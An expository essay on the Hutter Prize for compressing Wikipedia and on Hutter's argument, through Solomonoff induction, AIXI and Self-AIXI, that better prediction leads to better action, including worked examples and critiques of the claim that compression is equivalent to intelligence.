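# From optimal compression to optimal action: Hutter's argument for the Hutter Prize

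## The Hutter Prize and the ideas it rests on

The Hutter Prize is a data compression contest that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has funded since 2006. Entrants try to compress a fixed sample of the English Wikipedia into as few bytes as possible while still allowing a program to restore every character. Hutter pays anyone who beats the standing record by at least one percent. The prize is meant to encourage progress in artificial intelligence. Hutter holds that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently, so he treats a smaller file as evidence of a more intelligent program. File size can also be measured exactly, unlike intelligence, which is hard to define, as the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* points out.

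Prediction connects the two. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* gives the example of a short passage about markup languages with twelve words missing. A program can guess a few of them just by matching strings of letters, because the same phrases occur nearby. Knowing English grammar helps it guess a few more. One gap comes before the word "types", and the passage then lists a numeric type and a character type, so filling the gap with "two" takes some grasp of counting. If a program can guess a word, the compressed file doesn't need to spell it out in full, so anything that helps with guessing, from spelling to arithmetic, saves bytes.

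### The contest and its records

The file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of a Wikipedia dump from March 2006. About three quarters of it is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and markup. Compression must be lossless, so the restored copy must match the original byte for byte. Matt Mahoney gives a practical reason for this in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006). If the restored text only had to convey the same ideas, human judges would have to decide whether it did.

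Under the Hutter Prize's rules, an entrant submits a compressor that reads enwik9 and writes a self-extracting archive. The score is the combined size of the compressor and the archive. If program size didn't count, someone could submit a one-gigabyte decompressor containing all of enwik9, along with an archive of zero bytes. The rules also forbid the programs to read from a network or an outside dictionary.

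Each program may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, but no graphics processor. The time limit depends on the machine's speed and is about 49 hours on the organisers' test laptop. More computing power improves compression even when the algorithm stays the same, so Hutter limits it in order to reward ideas instead of hardware. Critics dispute this choice. One of the most successful early entrants cycled about twenty minutes to reach a computer with 512 MB of memory.

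The award is €500,000 times the fraction by which the new entry reduces the old total, so a one percent reduction earns €5,000. The fund does not shrink after a payment. Winners must publish their source code, so the next entrant can start from it.

The contest began with the first 100 MB of the same file (enwik8) and a fund of €50,000. Mahoney's program paq8f set the baseline at 18,324,887 bytes. Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four awards between 2006 and 2017 and reduced the total by about 17 percent, to 15,284,944 bytes. In 2020 Hutter increased the file size, the fund, and the limits on time, memory and disk tenfold. Progress on the larger file has been as follows.

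| Date | Entrant | Total size (bytes) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 (baseline) | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |

Five years of work thus took 5 percent off the baseline. The latest step, Orav and Knoll's *fx2-cmix* (2024), added simple language processing, such as tagging parts of speech, and put the articles in a better order. In the lecture *The Hutter Prize*, Alex Fraser (2026) says that nobody knows whether the winning programs gain by learning syntax, meaning, or only Wikipedia's formatting.

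The prize's table lists no record after September 2024, but a new one may be close. In *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, James Bowery (2026), who first proposed Wikipedia as the test file, reported in August 2026 that entries were arriving at thirty times the earlier rate. Bowery was testing software to help the judges keep up. One program prepared for submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on Ibrahim Marcouch's *cmix-lex*, also new, which builds on the 2024 winner.

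Programs that exceed the prize's hardware limits have already compressed the file further. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they make the same file. It lists their time and memory use but doesn't rank on them, and it pays no prize money. Its totals include the decompressor but not the compressor, so they are slightly smaller than the prize's. In March 2026 the leading program's total was 107,261,318 bytes, compared with 322,630,796 for the common program gzip. Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, then reached 105,388,353 bytes using a neural network as the only predictor, which ranked second in September. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that compressing or restoring the file this way takes about a week on two data-centre graphics processors. Downing adds that by late November a dozen hybrid programs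 could beat that score.

### How a prediction becomes a file

A modern compressor has two parts. The model reads the text symbol by symbol and, before each one, gives a probability to everything that could come next. The coder turns those probabilities into bits. A symbol to which the model gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits:

- a symbol given probability 1/2 costs 1 bit;
- a symbol given probability 1/8 costs 3 bits;
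- a symbol given probability 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits.

Doubling the probability of the symbol that does come next saves exactly one bit. The costs of successive symbols add up, and since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total for a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

code length = Σ log₂(1/P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)) = log₂(1/P(x₁…xₙ)),

where P(x₁…xₙ) is the probability that the model gave to the text as a whole. Developers train language models to minimise this same sum, so a better score in next-word prediction and a shorter ideal file are one quantity.

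A file holds only whole bits, but arithmetic coding can use 0.015 bits for a symbol because it encodes the entire text as a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose the alphabet is a, b, c and d, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The coder gives each letter a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, so a gets the numbers from 0 to 0.5, b those from 0.5 to 0.75, c those from 0.75 to 0.875, and d the rest. To encode "ac", it first narrows the range to a's share, 0 to 0.5. It then divides that range in the same proportions and takes c's share, 0.375 to 0.4375. Any number in this final range identifies the message. The range is 1/16 wide, so four binary digits, 0110, are enough to specify a number inside it, with one bit for the a and three for the c. Likely symbols barely narrow the range, so a long run of them can share a single bit. As Mahoney notes, the encoded text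 as a whole is within one bit of the ideal length.

Fraser compares this with Huffman coding, an older method that needs at least one whole bit for every symbol. For the message "aaaaaaaaaab" followed by an end marker, Huffman coding needs 14 bits. If the model assigns a, b and the end marker probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ideal length is about 10.8 bits. If it assigns them equal probabilities, the ideal length rises to 19 bits. The message is the same and the coder works equally well in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the model. This is why Fraser calls coding a solved problem and modelling the part where contestants can still gain.

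By the same arithmetic, the 2024 winner, at 0.886 bits per character, did about as well as a program that always gives the correct next character a probability of 54 percent. The 2019 baseline corresponds to 52 percent.

The decompressor restores the text by running an identical model. This model makes the same first prediction, decodes the first symbol, updates on that symbol, and continues. A model can therefore start with almost no knowledge and learn from the text as it goes. What it learns doesn't have to be stored, because the decompressor will learn the same things in the same order. Tommy He's network grows to 163 million parameters this way, while the submission includes only 4.33 MB of starting weights.

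Whatever the program does contain at the start counts towards the score. If M is the model and X the data, the total is

L(M) + log₂(1/P(X | M)),

with L(M) the length of the program that implements the model. The Hutter Prize's answers describe the two extremes. A model that simply stores enwik9 can give it probability 1, so the second term is zero, but the first is then as large as the file. A model that treats all files as equally likely is tiny and saves nothing. A good score needs a short program that nonetheless gives the real text a high probability.

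Hutter's own example is a string of a thousand digits that begins 14159 and ends 01989. Someone who sees no pattern can do no better than give each digit probability 1/10, which takes 3.32 bits per digit, or about 415 bytes in all, and can't predict the next digit. Someone who recognises the decimals of π can replace the string with a short program that computes them. The program can also compute digit 1,001, and it would hardly need to be longer to produce a million digits. Recognising π therefore both compresses the string and predicts how it continues. This insight is rather special, though, because counting how often each digit occurs, or which digits follow which, would not reveal it.

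### The shortest possible program

A program that prints a string can be treated as a compressed version of it. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the limit of lossless compression. Most strings cannot be compressed, because there are far fewer short files than long ones and two different files cannot share one archive. Fewer than one file in 250 can shrink by even a single byte. Text can be compressed because it is very unlike a typical string.

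The definition needs a computer to run the program on, the reference machine. The choice matters less than one might fear. A program written for one universal machine will run on another once someone puts a translator in front of it, and the translator has a fixed length. Changing the machine from U to V therefore changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

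where c depends on the two machines and not on x. For a gigabyte of text a constant the size of a translator is small change, though for a string of twenty characters it can swamp everything else. In the contest the reference machine is, in effect, an ordinary Windows or Linux PC.

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Mahoney gives a short proof by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, a program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least n bits. That program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes few digits to write, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. But it prints a string that no program shorter than n bits can print, which is a contradiction.

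Compression can therefore approach K(enwik9) only from above. Each winning entry sets an upper bound on the length of the shortest program, and even an entrant who reached the limit could not know it. A string can also have a very short description that nobody will find. Mahoney's example is a billion zero bytes encrypted under the password "foobar". A few lines of code generate it, but it looks like noise to anyone without the password.

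For a more practical estimate of how much further enwik9 could be compressed, both Hutter and Mahoney turn to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1950 Shannon had people guess a text one character at a time, and used their guesses to estimate that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. At 0.6 bits per character, enwik9 would take 75 MB. The current record is within Shannon's range, but this doesn't show that it is human-level, because the texts differ. Shannon's used only 26 letters and a space, whereas enwik9 also has capitals and punctuation, which make it harder to compress, and a good deal of markup, which is easy to predict.

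### From predicting to acting

Acting differs from compressing Wikipedia because an agent's actions partly determine what happens next, while a compressor's predictions don't change the text. Some outcomes are also better than others. Hutter informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

Someone who has just moved house can drive to work by the motorway or by a back road. The driver is the agent and the choice of road is the action. After each choice the driver receives a percept, which consists of an observation, such as the queue at the junction, and a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Here the reward could be minus the number of minutes spent driving. The environment is the rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the history of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next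 action from that history, for instance "take the motorway unless it took over forty minutes yesterday". The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it over a given number of future steps, called the horizon.

Now suppose the motorway always takes 30 minutes. The back road takes either 20 minutes every day or 45 minutes every day, and the driver considers the two equally likely. With a horizon of one morning, the motorway is the better choice, at 30 minutes against an average of 32.5. With a horizon of two mornings, the driver should try the back road first and take it again only if it was quick. The two trips then take either 40 or 75 minutes in total, an average of 57.5, against 60 for taking the motorway on both days.

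The driver makes the same predictions in both cases, and only the horizon changes the decision. Hutter's theory does include this further step, because its ideal agent, AIXI, combines the best possible predictor with an exhaustive search through future actions. The prize rewards only the predictor, which leaves open how much of acting well remains to be solved once someone has solved prediction.

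## Hutter's argument, step by step

Hutter's argument joins two older theories. Decision theory identifies an agent's best action given the probability of each outcome of each action, but it doesn't supply those probabilities. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s and 1970s, provides probabilities for almost any sequence of data, but it doesn't include actions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) puts Solomonoff's probabilities into decision theory to define an agent called AIXI. Everything AIXI has to learn about the world is in its predictor. The rest is planning, a calculation that needs no further knowledge. On the most favourable reading, then, better prediction improves the only part of an agent that learns.

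### From a short code to a forecast

Arithmetic coding turns good predictions into a short file. The argument also depends on the reverse, that a compressor which produces short files contains good predictions. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives an example with eight racehorses. Their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Someone who has to report the winners of many races in binary could number the horses and use three bits per race. They could instead give the favourite a one-bit codeword, the next three horses codewords of two, three and four bits, and the last four codewords of six bits each, which lowers the average to two bits per race.

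Someone who has the list of codewords but not the odds can work out the odds, because a codeword of l bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−l). The same method works for any code that can be decoded without ambiguity. The codeword lengths of such a code satisfy Kraft's inequality, Σ 2^(−l) ≤ 1, so the numbers 2^(−l) can serve as probabilities. Every lossless compressor therefore implies a forecast, even if its programmer didn't intend one. We can find out what it predicts after a given text by appending each possible continuation in turn and comparing the sizes of the compressed files.

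Bédard shows that no decodable code has a shorter average length than this one, because its codeword lengths match the true probabilities. The three-bit code implies that all eight horses are equally likely to win, so it uses an average of one extra bit per race. In general, the average number of bits a code wastes measures how far its implied probabilities are from the true ones, so a code that is shorter on average also gives a better forecast.

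Nobody knows the true probabilities behind a single file such as enwik9. For that case, the *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* on the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's website cites a related result, that the model with the smallest combined length (the quantity the prize scores) also best predicts future data.

### Solomonoff's predictor

A perfect compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. Solomonoff's predictor uses that program and all the longer ones too. Imagine running the reference machine on a program whose bits come from tossing a coin. The chance of tossing one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff gives a string x the probability that the output of such a random program starts with x:

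M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

If x is the data so far, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Programs whose output has already differed from x drop out of both sums, and the rest keep their weights. Hutter traces this method to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the facts, and to Ockham, who taught that one should prefer the simplest. Here a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down than another still counts, but with about a thousandth of the weight.

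How good are these predictions? Suppose the data are bits from a source with true probabilities μ. The predictor doesn't know μ, and the only assumption is that some program can compute it. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that, up to a constant,

Σₜ E[(M(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(0 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

The term inside the brackets is the squared gap between the predicted and the true probability of a 0 at step t. E averages this over the sequences the source might produce, and the sum runs over infinitely many steps. Since the right-hand side is finite, the gaps must shrink towards zero.

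For example, if the rule behind the data takes 1,000 bits to write down, the squared errors add up to about 347 at most. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 35,000. The bound depends on the complexity of the rule, not on the amount of data. It also doesn't limit when the errors occur, so they could come late in the sequence.

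For a source without randomness, such as the binary digits of π, Hutter gives a short proof based on compression. The shortest program that prints the sequence has length K. The sum M includes this program, so M gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). Encoding the sequence with M's predictions therefore takes at most K bits in total, even though the sequence is infinite. When M gives the correct next bit a probability p, encoding that bit takes log₂(1/p) bits. Because the total is finite, M can't make infinitely many sizeable mistakes. The factor (ln 2)/2 comes from the inequality (1 − p)² ≤ ½ ln(1/p), which bounds the squared error in terms of the number of bits used.

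People usually make predictions in order to decide something. Someone who hears a forecast has to choose whether to take an umbrella, and suffers a loss, say between 0 and 1, for getting wet or for carrying it in the sun. Let L_μ be the expected total loss of a person who knows the true probabilities and L_M that of a person who relies on Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter bounds the difference:

L_M − L_μ ≤ 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L_μ · ln 2 · K(μ)).

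With the same 1,000-bit rule, if the informed person loses 0.1 per decision on average, the other person loses at most 0.018 more per decision over a million decisions, and at most 0.0017 more over a hundred million. The step from predicting well to acting well is therefore a theorem for choices like carrying an umbrella, which don't affect the weather being predicted.

### Predicting a world that reacts

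To cover actions that do have effects, Hutter gives each program an input. A program now reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each, so a percept can depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. Write aₜ for the action at step t and eₜ for the percept. The universal mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that print e₁…eₙ when they read a₁…aₙ.

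In the two-road example, one program prints "30 minutes" whenever it reads "motorway" and "20 minutes" whenever it reads "back road". Another prints the same time for the motorway but "45 minutes" for the back road. Both fit the history until the driver first tries the back road, when the travel time rules out one of them. Rewards are part of the percepts, so by learning to predict percepts, the agent also learns what earns reward.

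Solomonoff's convergence result still holds with actions included, because the proof can treat them as known inputs, or "pure spectators" as Hutter puts it. In any computable environment, ξ's predictions of what follows the actions the agent takes approach the true probabilities. But a choice also depends on what the other actions would have led to, and the result doesn't guarantee that ξ predicts this accurately.

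### The AIXI equation

AIXI chooses its action at step k by the following rule:

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ. The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the current step and m is the last step that the agent counts, so the horizon is m − k + 1 steps.
- aₖ is the action at step k.
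- eₖ is the percept that follows it, made up of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ.
- U is the reference machine, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits.
- U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the string of percepts that q prints when it reads those actions.
- Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the universal mixture ξ, here the weight of one complete history up to step m.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward that the agent would collect in that history from now on.
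- Σ_eₖ adds up the results for all percepts that could come at step k. Each carries its weight, so the sum works as an average.
- max_aₖ₊₁ is the best result that any action at step k+1 can reach.
- arg max_aₖ returns the best action itself instead of its result.

The alternation of max and Σ is called expectimax, and it can be worked out backward from the last step, m. For each history the agent could have at step m, it averages the reward for each possible action over the percepts that might follow, then chooses the action with the highest average. That average is the value of the history. At step m−1, the agent uses these values to choose between the actions that lead to those histories. It continues like this back to step k.

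The maxima and averages alternate so that the agent chooses, sees what happens and then chooses again. If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to fix all its actions in advance and could not react to what it saw. If all the averages came first, it would know the future before choosing.

The equation has no separate learning rule. The actions and percepts before step k have already happened, so their values in the formula are fixed. A program that would have printed a different past fails the condition under the last sum and adds nothing to it. As the history grows, fewer programs match it, and the agent plans using only those. Hutter (2012) points out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so chance events need no special treatment either.

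The rule still needs finite sets of actions and percepts, a reference machine and a horizon. Once these are chosen, it is fully specified. This is what Hutter (2005) means in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* by reducing the conceptual problems of AI to purely computational ones. But the computational problems are severe. No program can compute ξ exactly, so the equation defines an agent but doesn't explain how to build one.

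### A choice between left and right

Suppose only two programs are consistent with the history. Program A is 10 bits long, and in it "left" yields a reward of 0.5 at every step and "right" yields none. Program B is 12 bits long, and in it "left" also yields 0.5, but "right" yields 1. The weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of four to one, so the agent gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2.

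With m steps to go, always choosing left earns 0.5m under either program. The agent learns nothing from it, because A and B agree about left. If the agent tries right first, it finds out at once which program is true. With probability 0.2 the program is B, and the agent stays with right and earns m in all. With probability 0.8 it is A. The agent then earns nothing on the first step and goes back to left for the other m − 1. The expected total is

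0.2 · m + 0.8 · 0.5(m − 1) = 0.6m − 0.4.

This is more than 0.5m only if m is greater than 4. With three steps to go, the agent expects 1.5 from staying left and 1.4 from trying right, so it stays left. With ten steps to go, it expects 5.0 from staying left and 5.6 from trying right, so it tries right. It does so immediately, because each step of delay would lower its expected reward by 0.1.

As with the driver's two roads, only the horizon changes the decision, and prediction doesn't help choose its length. Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. The horizon also matters in less artificial settings. A chess agent that looks only one reward ahead plays very badly, even if it receives points for the pieces on the board.

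The example also shows how AIXI explores. It tries right when the information is likely to gain it more reward than it gives up by trying, and it stops exploring once it is certain. It has no separate reward for novelty. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts this among AIXI's strengths, because a bonus for surprising observations would also reward useless ones. Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, both co-wrote that report.

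### In what sense AIXI is optimal

With ten steps to go, three policies for the same example earn the following.

| Policy | Reward if A is true | Reward if B is true | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Always right | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Right first, then whichever pays more (AIXI) | 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |

If A is true, AIXI earns less than an agent that always goes left. Its advantage is in the last column. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. It doesn't have the highest reward in every environment.

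Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence in 2007. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where μ runs over all computable environments and V(π, μ) is the value of the policy there, on a scale where no environment can pay more than 1 in total. The formula makes Hutter's informal definition exact. V stands for achieving goals and the sum for the wide range of environments, with simple environments counting for more. The last column of the table is a miniature of it, with two environments and no rescaling.

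AIXI scores highest because it maximises the same average that the measure computes. Someone who doubts that the measure captures intelligence therefore has no reason to accept the ranking, and Hutter acknowledges this gap. He believes that this kind of ordering is reliable but has no proof, which would establish that AIXI is universally optimal. Hutter defends the approach by comparing it to the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The standard solution starts by treating all odds as equally likely and then maximises expected winnings. Statisticians widely call this solution optimal, although a different starting assumption would change it. AIXI likewise maximises its expected reward across all computable environments, but it starts by assuming that short programs are more probable, and how short a program is depends somewhat on the reference machine.

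Hutter also proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the table, always going right fails this requirement, since AIXI earns as much under B and more under A. But the requirement is modest, and always going left meets it because no policy earns more when A is true.

Hutter shows that no agent can be guaranteed in general to soon do almost as well as an agent that knows the true environment, so AIXI has no general counterpart to the loss bound for umbrellas. One reason is that some first moves are irreversible. Another is that finding the right action can take far longer than learning to predict. Suppose a lock gives a reward of 1 for a single correct 20-bit number and 0 for every other. If the number has no pattern, the rule takes about 20 bits to describe, plus a constant, so a predictor's total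 error is small. But the agent may fail 1,048,575 times before it finds the number. Its predictions would be good throughout, because it would correctly expect each of these attempts to fail. In general, the number of wrong actions can grow like 2^K(μ), while the prediction bound grows like K(μ).

For this reason, Hutter stated the central claim of the 2003 paper, that AIXI is universally optimal, as an expectation and not as a theorem. Partial results exist for classes of environments, such as repeated games and slot machines, in which some single policy eventually earns as much per step as an agent that knows the environment. An agent built like AIXI, but with a mixture over just such a class, also eventually earns that much. In 2005 Hutter listed bounds on the value of AIXI itself as a core open question and offered 100 to 500 euros for progress. Even for the simplest case, where AIXI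 is rewarded for correct predictions and would be expected to be an excellent predictor, he reported in 2012 that only weak and limited results existed.

### "Key" or "equivalent"

Hutter makes the claim in two parts on the prize's website, Human Knowledge Compression Contest. He says one can prove that better compressors predict better, and that predicting the environment well is "key" to acting well. He claims a proof only for the first part. Getting from a model to rational actions also requires decision theory, and the formal definition of intelligence combines compression with utility maximisation. Elsewhere on the website, Hutter is less careful. He states that lossless compression implies AI, and refers readers to Mahoney's rationale for why compression is "equivalent to AI".

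Mahoney wrote in 2006 that Hutter had proved in 2000 that finding the optimal behaviour of a rational agent is equivalent to compressing its observations. In Mahoney's account, the optimal agent guesses that the shortest program consistent with its history controls the environment. *Towards a universal theory of artificial intelligence based on algorithmic probability* (Hutter, 2000) offers "strong arguments" in its abstract, rather than a proof, that AIXI behaves optimally.

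*Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence* (Bowery, 2006), posted to an AI newsgroup in August 2006, quoted Mahoney's passage. David Kinny replied that the 2000 paper doesn't mention compression. He granted that an agent with the exact probabilities of its observations could use them both to maximise reward and to compress the observations optimally. But he objected that a method that searches through all possible programs is of no use to anyone with realistic resources. Mahoney answered that the prize served the "lesser goal" of modelling language, and that AIXI merely helped to justify the approach.

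What Kinny granted is correct but doesn't establish equivalence, because two tasks can use the same probabilities and still differ. The choice between left and right shows this in two ways. First, an agent that acts on the shortest consistent program believes A, goes left, sees A confirmed and goes left again. Over 100 steps it can expect a reward of 50, while AIXI, which gives B some weight, can expect 59.6. So Mahoney's description doesn't fit AIXI. Second, AIXI acts differently at horizons of three and ten even though its predictions are identical, so no compressor, however good, can determine what to do.

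The theorems do support the weaker word, "key", in a specific sense. Hutter shows that if the planner has the true probabilities of what follows every possible action, no policy has a higher expected reward than the planner's. Planning in this design needs predictions, and they are the only input the agent has to learn. The reasoning shows how to build an agent from a predictor, but it doesn't show that every agent that acts well must contain a good predictor. Hutter's more recent work also keeps prediction and planning separate. Genewein and colleagues write that the AIXI recipe would add explicit planning and decision-making to an increasingly universal predictor.

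### What the argument takes for granted

The prize pays for a smaller compressed copy of enwik9. Even if all the theorems hold, concluding that a smaller copy leads to a more capable agent requires four assumptions.

One is that skill at predicting recorded text carries over to predicting the results of one's own actions. The programs in ξ take actions as input, and nothing in enwik9 can serve as that input, although Wikipedia describes many actions and their results. The Human Knowledge Compression Contest defends using text by arguing that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, so a program could form a picture of a house to the right of a tree without ever seeing one. It cites the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller as evidence. Mahoney concedes that some knowledge, such as how to swim, can't come from words, but thinks that no verbal test could reveal its absence.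 That is a fair answer when the test is a conversation, but some agents will need physical skills such as swimming.

The argument also assumes that what holds at the optimum holds for small improvements toward it. Hutter's results concern the ideal mixture, whereas the most recent award went to an entry that cut the previous record by 1.6 percent. The left and right example shows how loosely bits and rewards can be connected. With ten steps to go, the agent tries right whenever it gives program B a probability above 1/11, or about 0.09. Suppose B is true. A better predictor that raises B's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would save 2.2 bits in encoding that right gives a reward of 1, without changing the agent's behavior. Raising the probability from 0.08 to 0.10 would save only 0.3 bits but double the agent's reward from 5 to 10. The total file size includes both kinds of saving without distinguishing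 them.

The theory ignores how much computation planning takes. Expectimax examines every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon, and the number of sequences multiplies with each step, so anyone who builds an agent has to replace it with a method that needs less computation. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) approximates AIXI with two separate algorithms. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, does the learning, and Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all, does the planning. Improving the learning algorithm doesn't make the search easier unless the new predictions happen to simplify it.

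Finally, the theory assumes that someone supplies the reward. AIXI receives the reward as a number with every percept and takes it as given. Hutter expects people to provide it, since they will form the agent's environment and will want to dictate what counts as good. In a passage headed "No Intelligence without Goals" in the introduction to his 2005 book, he observes that nobody knows the right utility function in advance, except in special cases. AIXI can learn which actions bring reward only from the rewards it receives, and enwik9 contains none.

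## The view that a good enough predictor does most of the work

Prediction and planning may be less separate than the AIXI equation suggests. People usually write with some purpose, so a program that predicts their next words also reproduces the results of their planning. An agent could likewise predict its own later actions instead of searching for the best ones. If prediction can replace most of the planning in this way, the prize measures more of intelligence than it seems to.

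### Answering by imitation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Mahoney argues that ideal text prediction would be enough to pass it. Suppose a machine can compute P(s), the probability that people would write s, for any string s. For a question q and a possible answer a, it can then compute

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

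and draw its answer from this distribution. If nine people in ten would reply "Paris" and the tenth "no idea", the machine replies in the same proportions. Since q can be the whole conversation so far, later answers will also fit earlier ones. The procedure involves no reward, no horizon and no search.

Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the same P, and that the judge notices any answer that departs from it. Mahoney argues that dropping either assumption only helps the machine. If people differ, the judge will attribute small oddities to normal variation. A judge who can't tell a likely answer from an unlikely one will miss more of the machine's errors.

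Although people handle language well, Mahoney argues that they can't compress text because a decompressor has to reproduce the compressor's probabilities exactly, and a person's sense of what is likely shifts from moment to moment. A computer can repeat its calculation exactly, so once it has a good model, compression takes only a little extra work.

A model of text also helps with tasks that have a right answer. A speech recogniser receives a sound x and looks for the sentence s that makes P(x | s) · P(s) largest. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost the same, so P(x | s) is similar for both, and the choice depends mainly on P(s), which the text model supplies. The recogniser still needs a model of how sentences sound, which it can't get from text.

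The imitating machine can't improve on the people it imitates. If 30 percent of people answer a hard question correctly, the machine is right about 30 percent of the time, and a more accurate P would bring it closer to 30 percent, not to 100. It could always give the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random, but if 60 percent of people make the same mistake, it would then be wrong every time. It could predict what an expert would say, but then it would only do as well as the experts. To do better, it needs a criterion for judging answers and a way to find better ones. Mahoney's argument includes neither, and neither is necessary for it, because passing Turing's test requires only human-like replies.

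### An agent that predicts itself

An agent that imitated itself, and made a small improvement each time, would not have this ceiling. Hutter touched on the idea in 2003, when he suggested treating the agent's own actions as random variables and predicting them in the same way as percepts. Catt, Grau Moya, Hutter and colleagues (2023) defined such an agent in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* and called it Self-AIXI.

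Self-AIXI is designed to reduce the waste in AIXI's planning. AIXI searches through its possible futures, takes one action, and then searches again from scratch. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero save some of this effort by training a neural network to predict the move that the search will choose, then using the network to guide later searches. Self-AIXI takes this approach to the extreme and searches only one step ahead.

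It has two mixtures. One is ξ, AIXI's mixture over environments. The other, ζ, is a mixture over policies and serves as the agent's model of itself:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h),

where h is the history so far, π(a | h) is the probability that policy π takes action a, and ω(π | h) is the weight of that policy. After each action, the agent multiplies every policy's weight by π(a | h)/ζ(a | h). Policies that gave the action a high probability gain weight, just as environments gain weight in ξ when they predict the percepts well.

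The agent uses both mixtures to estimate what each action is worth. Instead of a fixed horizon it has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as one now. The estimates are

Q(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r + γ · V(hae)],

V(h) = Σ_a ζ(a | h) · Q(h, a),

where e is the next percept, r is the reward in it, and hae is the history extended by a and e. The factor 1 − γ scales the values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth exactly 1. Self-AIXI takes the action with the largest Q(h, a).

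In AIXI's version of the second line, V(h) would be the largest Q(h, a), because AIXI assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI instead averages Q(h, a) over the actions it predicts it will take, and maximises only when choosing its current action.

One of the original paper's formulas for Q differs slightly in that it uses the policies' weights from before the action under consideration. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that this conflicts with the rest of the original paper and is probably a slip. An agent that considers going right should also account for the evidence that going right would give it about its own policy. The equations above include this update.

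The earlier choice between left and right shows how much depends on ζ. With ten steps to go and no discounting, staying left is worth 5.0, and AIXI's plan of trying right once and then keeping whichever action gives more reward is worth 5.6. Self-AIXI has to predict what it would do after trying right. If it expects to go back to left whatever happens, trying right is worth only 4.7 (a 0.2 chance of earning 1, then nine steps at 0.5), so it stays left. If it expects to keep whichever action gives more reward, trying right is worth 5.6, as it is for AIXI. Self-AIXI tries right only if it thinks the probability that it would keep the better action is above one third.

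### When self-prediction catches up with search

Self-AIXI can learn to predict that it will act sensibly, because its actions keep improving on its predictions. It takes the action with the highest estimated value, which is never below the average estimated value of the actions ζ predicts. If the action is better than what ζ predicted, ζ updates on it, and the next improvement starts from the updated prediction. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects each estimate of value using the estimate that follows it.

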